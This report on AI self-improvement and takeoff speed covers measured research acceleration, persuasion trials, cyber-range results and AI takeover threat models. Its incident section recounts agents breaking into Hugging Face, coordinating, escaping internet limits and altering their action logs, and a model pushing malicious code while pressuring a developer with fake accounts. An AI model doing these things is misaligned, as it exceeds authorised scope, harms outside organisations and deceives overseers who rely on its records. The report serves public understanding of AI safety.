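Cunningham and colleagues used one such estimate, the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff, when they judged that the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself. If the real gain was only twofold, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would raise research productivity by about 4% instead of 9%, and the loop would be even further from sustaining itself. METR thinks an experiment comparing people with and without AI on a task like the NanoGPT contest would be very informative but hard to organise.

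## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies already have much of the information that outside researchers try to get from trials and surveys. They know how their own staff use AI and how capable their unreleased models are. But nearly all the figures they publish are self-reported, and each company defines its figures differently, so readers can't directly compare Anthropic's with OpenAI's. Most of the figures describe how much research work AI does, not whether AI is improving faster. For most of 2026, the public evidence suggested that it was not improving faster.

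### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues report, from Anthropic's own count, that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. AI's share of code can rise without engineers handing over any of their work. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude writes another 400, Claude's share is 80%. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where lines of code per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to a company figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If Claude wrote seven-eighths of the code by then, people were still writing about as many lines as in 2024, and all of Claude's code was additional. That code can be valuable, but some of it is probably for tests and tools that nobody would have bothered to write before.

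Anthropic has also tried to measure research work itself. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), points out that although Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks, Anthropic recorded none that Claude completed fully autonomously.

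Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings. Overly generous ratings would inflate the 26%. The rise since February is harder to explain that way, unless the ratings became more generous over those six months.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), a person had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Naam notes that even on tasks a person could do in under 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

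### Whether progress has sped up

The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have hardly started to rise faster, though they should have if all this automation had greatly accelerated AI research. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. This difference is too small to mean much, since it depends on which two models one compares.

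The index's yearly growth nearly doubled around April 2024. Automation is an unlikely cause, because AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in January 2025. Growth has since been steady and fast, at 15 points a year. Each doubling of effective compute corresponds to about 4.5 points, so this rate is equivalent to effective compute growing tenfold each year.

The best models' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, has also risen quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports a rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

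These measurements became hard to interpret just as automation increased rapidly. In its May 2026 update, METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model solves nearly every task in a test, researchers can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a margin of error extending past 20 hours because METR had so little data on long tasks. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon was only 27 minutes.

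Naam compares METR's results with OpenAI's records of its own research. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. The equivalent time horizon for research tasks inside OpenAI was about 15 minutes, and the July figure was no higher than the figure for January through July. Naam then uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five extra points on the index double the time horizon to estimate that GPT-6 Astra should manage about 11 hours, 44 times the figure from OpenAI's records.

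He grants that the two kinds of task differ. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, whereas a researcher's request may depend on months of earlier work that nobody has written down. The trend may also be flat because researchers give better models harder tasks of the same length, which could keep the success rate level while the models' abilities grow. Still, OpenAI's records are the closest available measure of whether AI can do a company's research unaided, and they suggest that it mostly can't yet.

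### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

AI can do far more of the work without speeding up progress because the work needed to sustain the same pace keeps growing. AI companies have roughly tripled their staff and chips each year, and this has produced a steady pace of improvement. Suppose a company's research labour has to triple each year to keep up this pace. If the company hires 50% more people and AI doubles what each of them achieves, labour triples and progress continues as before. Progress would have slowed without AI, but test scores would still follow a straight line, so an outsider could not see from them that automation had a large effect.

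Companies also automate the easiest tasks first. Once writing code takes little effort, researchers spend more of their time waiting for experiments or deciding which results to believe.

New methods also take time to show up in public scores. A training method that an agent discovers in June may go into a model that finishes training in September and reaches the public in December. Until then, only the company knows about the improvement. This delay mattered because the public scores of 2026 left out the models with which Anthropic seems to have made its fastest progress.

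### The twofold test at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, treats "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" as a warning sign. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

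In September, the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI, but estimated one of at least 1.5 times. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, estimated 1.7 times.

METR then published an outside estimate on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including training records, computing use and results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. The main measurement behind this, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that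 scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result can be true even though the public index grew steadily. The public index follows the best released model from any company, while METR followed one company and included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Adding the internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

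METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of the confidence interval. AI's contribution therefore falls a little short of the twofold test on METR's central numbers, but the uncertainty range easily includes a factor of two.

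People close to the matter disagree about whether Anthropic has met its own definition of dramatic acceleration. Just before METR's publication, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" that definition, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

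The finding deserves to be taken seriously because METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models, and because the result contradicted its own staff's expectations. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

But outsiders can check very little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. He agreed with many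 of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research.

METR also lists ways in which its number could mislead. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, the kind at which AI improves fastest, so the acceleration may be limited to such tasks. The earlier growth rate may have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary year look fast. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, some of its later gains might come from catching up.

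### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Progress that is twice as fast is not necessarily self-sustaining. For that, each gain in AI has to lead to another gain at least as large, without more people or chips from outside. The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, 15% more research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, comes from following one round of the loop:

1. A new model scores one point higher than the last, and using it raises research effort by 15%.
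2. With the return to research, r, at 1, 15% more effort leads to about 15% more algorithmic efficiency.
3. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, so a 15% gain adds about one point.

The first point then produces a second, and the loop barely sustains itself. The exact threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15.4%, where 6.5 is the slope Cunningham and colleagues found when they compared models' scores with the computing power used to train them.

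Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which comes to only 9% per point when spread over 16 points. At that rate, each point gained would lead to about 0.56 of another, so the gains would shrink with each round.

The answer depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, which researchers dispute. The next table repeats the calculation for three of the published estimates of that speed and for two sizes of productivity gain. It uses Cunningham and colleagues' formula and their assumption that research effort has tripled each year.

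| Yearly gain in efficiency | Extra effort needed per point | Points returned per point, fourfold gain | Points returned per point, twofold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6-fold | 9% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The loop sustains itself only if algorithms improve tenfold a year and the engineers' fourfold gain is real. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's productivity survey, is too small in every row. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold recently, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

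Even the table overstates the loop's strength, because it treats a fourfold gain in people's productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the gain in research tends to be smaller, because labour is only one input to research. If labour makes up a third of research spending and computing power the rest, making people four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold. Each point then adds 3% instead of 9%. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the loop would have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself, or about 11 times as strong if productivity only doubled.

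Naam reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that, on the best current data, the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with almost any other technology, and he expects superhuman results in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check every answer. But he doubts that the loop will run away to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

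The economics blog Noahpinion published Naam's essay, and its later post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his case in four claims: AI can automate only short stretches of research, each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up, faster progress needs exponentially more computing power and money, and there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's findings have since made the fourth claim out of date, at least for Anthropic. The post also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who support the third claim. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the one before.

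The main reply to Naam is that the feedback loop is getting stronger, which an average over 16 points would hide. Early language models were no use to researchers, so even large improvements in them did not speed up research, while a similar improvement today changes how a whole company works. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues also judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

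The most recent staff estimates would support this if they were reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the formula above, a real doubling of research effort would pass the 15% threshold if the models had improved by less than 4.5 points over those months. If only labour had doubled, and labour made up a third of research, the improvement would have to be less than 1.5 points.

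METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, the way it framed its questions, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR's measurement of actual progress gives another way to estimate the strength of the loop. Suppose each point gained leads to half a point more. One point from human researchers and new chips then leads to another half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches two. A loop at half the strength needed to sustain itself can therefore double the pace of progress while staff and chips keep growing, but it would fade if they stopped. To make progress 1.7 times as fast, each point would have to lead to about 0.4 of another.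 The loop would then need to become about two and a half times as strong to sustain itself, a smaller gap than Naam's.

This estimate assumes that the loop has had time to take full effect. If Anthropic's progress is still speeding up, as METR thinks it could be, the loop is stronger than 0.4 and may already be above the threshold. In its first year, a loop just above the threshold would look much the same as one about to level off.

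The clearest sign of self-sustaining acceleration would be progress that kept speeding up while a company's staff and chips stayed the same. No leading company is holding these constant. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up at Anthropic, but that compute was still growing. Hyperdimensional cites some sceptics who object that Anthropic's gains seem to come from compute spending that is rising even faster than its models' abilities.

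METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow Anthropic over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. Human researchers still direct the work, and they told METR that progress comes mainly from AI assisting them and much less from AI working on its own. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

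A change of that kind could come suddenly. Noahpinion describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI now excels, because both reward persistence in collecting many fairly easy results. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and within three years they were proving new theorems. If AI research follows the same path, past averages will understate the strength of the loop. The comparison is weakest where research needs large experiments, since a proof takes almost no resources to check and a new training method may need thousands of chips.

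Better data could narrow these estimates without revealing any company's methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on the computing power used to train models since 2024, and on how research spending is divided among people, experiments and AI agents. The computing data would help settle which row of the table is right, and the spending data would show how much of a company's research a gain in labour can affect. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing.

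## Tests and incidents that show how vulnerable society is and how fast it responds

The growth models assume that an AI company pays for its chips and researchers. An AI slightly better than people might also persuade someone to hand them over or, as in Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, steal time on other people's servers. In Jones's equation, with λ at 0.6, an AI that got ten times as many chips would improve about four times as fast, even if its feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself. People who noticed in time could cut the AI off, and an alarmed government could slow down all work on AI.

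Society's weaknesses also affect how capable an AI has to be before it counts as far beyond human. It has to beat the best experts at nearly everything if the measure is test scores, but it may need much less ability if the measure is its power over events. If most companies' networks are easy to break into, ten thousand copies of an AI that is only as good as a skilled hacker could do more than one genius could in a well-defended world.

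### Persuasion

Any chatbot can try to persuade people, because this takes only a text connection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI competed with people at persuasion, with almost 19,000 conversations involving 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

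In three of the experiments, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Others chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, which let the researchers subtract any change that had nothing to do with persuasion. The remaining shifts were:

| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
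| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them trained for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, and the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No human had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

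The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It was then no better than the best people, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human persuaders are already near the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. People changed their views more in conversations that contained more factual claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Outside an experiment, though, an AI doesn't have to write slowly, and it can hold thousands of conversations at the same time.

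In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser, than people who had chatted about something neutral.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. To keep people's support, an AI would have to keep talking to them, and most people would not talk to a stranger for 14 minutes without being paid.

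The experiments also tested something much easier than what an AI would need to do to escape its limits. Persuading an engineer to hand over a password, or a minister to drop an investigation, is harder than moving a stranger's opinion on a policy by 13 points, because the engineer and the minister have strong reasons to refuse and colleagues they can ask. But an AI might need only one engineer in a thousand to agree.

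### Breaking into computer networks

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The test has 32 steps, from exploring a small company's network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

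A few weeks later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same test in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and estimates the trend on shorter security tasks. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend. The institute couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the new models solved nearly all of them.

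Nobody was defending either of the simulated networks, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but it couldn't say how the model would do against good defences.

The AI Security Institute therefore built a harder test. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, never succeeded. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the institute had not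 expected any public model to pass the test in 2026. Experts had spent five months building the network, and the fastest run took a little over five hours.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into them, as they should have had to. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably benefited from the same mistake and still failed, so the improvement since July looks real even if the test was easier than intended.

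An earlier assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security testing firm Irregular, was less alarming. It found that the model could consistently find and use serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Both results can be true because "hardened" covers a wide range of defenses, and a network without a security team is one of the easier hardened targets to attack.

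The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the December test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team. But its deputy technology chief thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own.

For an AI looking for resources, the low cost may matter more than the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168. If an attack at that price worked against only one organisation in 50, each break-in would cost about $8,400, and an attacker could try thousands of targets at once. But a break-in doesn't necessarily provide computing power. An ordinary company's office machines can't run a leading AI model. The data centres that can are expensive and closely managed, and their operators would probably notice if thousands of chips were diverted to other work.

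### Laboratory work by beginners

An AI without robots needs people to do physical work for it, and those people may have little training. The best evidence on how far AI can guide beginners is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks modelled on producing a virus from its known genetic code. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The other half had only the internet.

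In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, which was not a significant difference. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to succeed when they planned the trial. With the low success rates they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

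They later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for beginners using those models. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, but the models often gave wrong details in the more technical tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, evidently because watching someone use equipment taught them things that written instructions didn't.

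Other results suggest that AI helps more. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. The institute also reported internal studies in which beginners succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, which could explain much of the gap between the two findings.

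The models in Hong and colleagues' trial are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The trial is good evidence that, in 2025, a chatbot that did well on biology exams could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It gives little idea of how a much better model could help a trained technician, who would know when an instruction made no sense.

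### When agents entered real systems

In 2026, AI agents also broke into real computers that their developers had not meant them to touch. The best-documented case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to work on alone. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to alter the records of their actions.

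METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

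Some break-ins took longer to become public. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The earliest case dated from April, so the public learned of it about three months later.

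In July, while the AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to slip malicious code into software maintained by real people outside the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure a developer to approve the code, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, but the developer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute responded within about an hour of the alert and found no real-world harm. The institute has since searched about 40,000 records of older tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

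*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why the model had done this. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Editing its notes to make clear that the target was a real person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Overseers therefore can't just ask a model whether its plan is harmful and trust it to act on its answer.

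Developers had told all these agents to attack something as part of a security test, and the agents failed to stay within bounds. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that AI will seek power when nobody has asked it to attack anything, but better evidence that careful organisations can lose track of what their agents are doing. The Indian Express reports that Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents, so the problem isn't limited to one company's methods.

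Known incidents probably make detection look faster than it is, because they exclude intrusions that nobody has noticed. Even taking a week to discover an intrusion might be too slow in a takeoff.

Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could keep running outside their developers' computers, in networks that would be hard to shut down. This would matter more for the speed of takeoff than a brief intrusion does, because the AI could keep gathering resources. No published account of these incidents describes an agent that kept itself running in this way.

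### Defence and adaptation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people worried about superintelligence focus too much on intelligence and too little on power. An AI gets power only if people give it access to money, machines and important decisions, or fail to stop it from taking them. They expect organisations to demand reliable work on small jobs before trusting AI with large ones. They also point out that many defences work no matter how clever the attacker is. An email filter that blocks a dangerous link blocks it whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

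Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and sometimes get them first. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, through a programme aimed at defensive security. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several leading models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. Its staff found and fixed several flaws, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The UK government has also begun testing such models for its own defence, though *When AI leaves the lab* warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean good results on real systems.

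Whether defenders keep up depends partly on how long they have before attackers get equally good tools. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview's results within about a month, so the head start promised to defenders was shrinking faster than expected. After finding a flaw, defenders still have to repair it. A large software company can repair its own product in a day, but a hospital may depend on old equipment that nobody can update. The National Cyber Security Centre now recommends repairing exposed systems within hours and treating any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

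Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many security benchmarks, yet its launch didn't cause the predicted catastrophe. This is some evidence of resilience, but companies limit what the public versions of their models will do, and criminals may need months to make good use of a new tool. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

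Chan and colleagues distinguish between computer security, where AI could speed up both attack and defence so that they roughly keep pace, and biology, where defence might fall behind. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured and then given to people one at a time. Defenders could therefore be months behind even if AI designed both the virus and the vaccine in an afternoon.

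Bostrom presents a more general version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for helpful technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear explosion from cheap, common materials. Governments can't watch everybody or reliably act together, and among billions of people a few would want to use such a weapon.

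Even very good defences could fail in that situation. Suppose a million people could cause a disaster and one in 100,000 of them tried each year. Defenders would face ten attempts a year. If they stopped 99% of them, one would still succeed about every ten years.

Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't depend on AI. But AI-driven research would produce discoveries faster, leaving society less time to prepare for each one. The trial by Hong and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, because access to expert knowledge wasn't enough for most beginners to succeed. If practical skill stays hard to pass on, fewer people will be able to use a dangerous discovery.

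A vulnerable society doesn't always mean a faster takeoff, because a large disaster would damage the industries AI depends on. The most advanced chips come from a few factories with suppliers all over the world. An AI that wrecked the economy, or helped someone else do so, might lose its supply of chips for years. It would need people's cooperation until it could run factories and power stations on its own.

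An AI may be able to get human cooperation honestly, since companies already spend their AI revenue on more chips, which is legal and much easier than theft. Most of the tests and incidents concern an AI acting against its owners' wishes, but owners who want it to grow could help it more than any stolen network could.

### Pauses and restraint

Companies slowed some of their own work in 2026, mostly after incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

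OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). Shortly afterwards, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

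The interruption was short. According to Diario TI, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to six weeks after the date planned for the model it had shelved. At the February rate of progress on security tasks, a six-week delay would leave the length of task that AI can handle about 20% shorter than without the delay. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed over a period that included the company's pause, so any effect of the pause was too small to prevent that increase.

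Short pauses would matter more in a fast takeoff. If AI were improving ten times as fast as now, a six-week pause would delay more than a year's worth of progress at today's pace. But companies would also be more tempted to continue, because one that paused while its rivals carried on would fall behind by that much progress.

Competition already limits what one company's restraint can achieve. The AI Security Institute tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that they trailed the best models in cybersecurity by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It warned that this might not hold after the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that the institute thinks open-weight models could match the December results in 2027. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded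 it, so a pause after that point would do little to keep the ability from attackers.

Anthropic changed its own rules for a similar reason. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new rules, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Their agreement suggests that some leading companies would accept a slower pace if others did too, but it doesn't commit any of them to a particular speed.

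Governments have so far relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). Such an accord could help auditors notice trouble sooner, but it gives no official the authority to stop a training run.

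Britain's position is weaker still in one respect, because it depends on access to models built mostly by American companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. They think the institute's access has been under threat.

The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the automation of AI research, and the government published the letter on 30 November. According to Inc. Russia, the institute warned that this automation could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027, and that researchers lack reliable evidence that existing safety methods would control more powerful systems. It also acknowledged that a shortage of chips or data might slow progress. It plans to publish draft standards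 for monitoring and risk management, which would again be voluntary. Burnham said the same day that the world had reached a "tipping point" with AI, and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

Society can also slow AI without passing a law on it. New data centres need land, power and planning permission, and local opponents can withhold some of these. Data Center Watch, a project that follows such disputes, counted about $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by early 2025. Companies can often build somewhere else, so many of these disputes probably delayed construction by months. Such delays would matter most if progress depended on adding chips rapidly, and least if a takeoff came from better software running on chips that companies already own.

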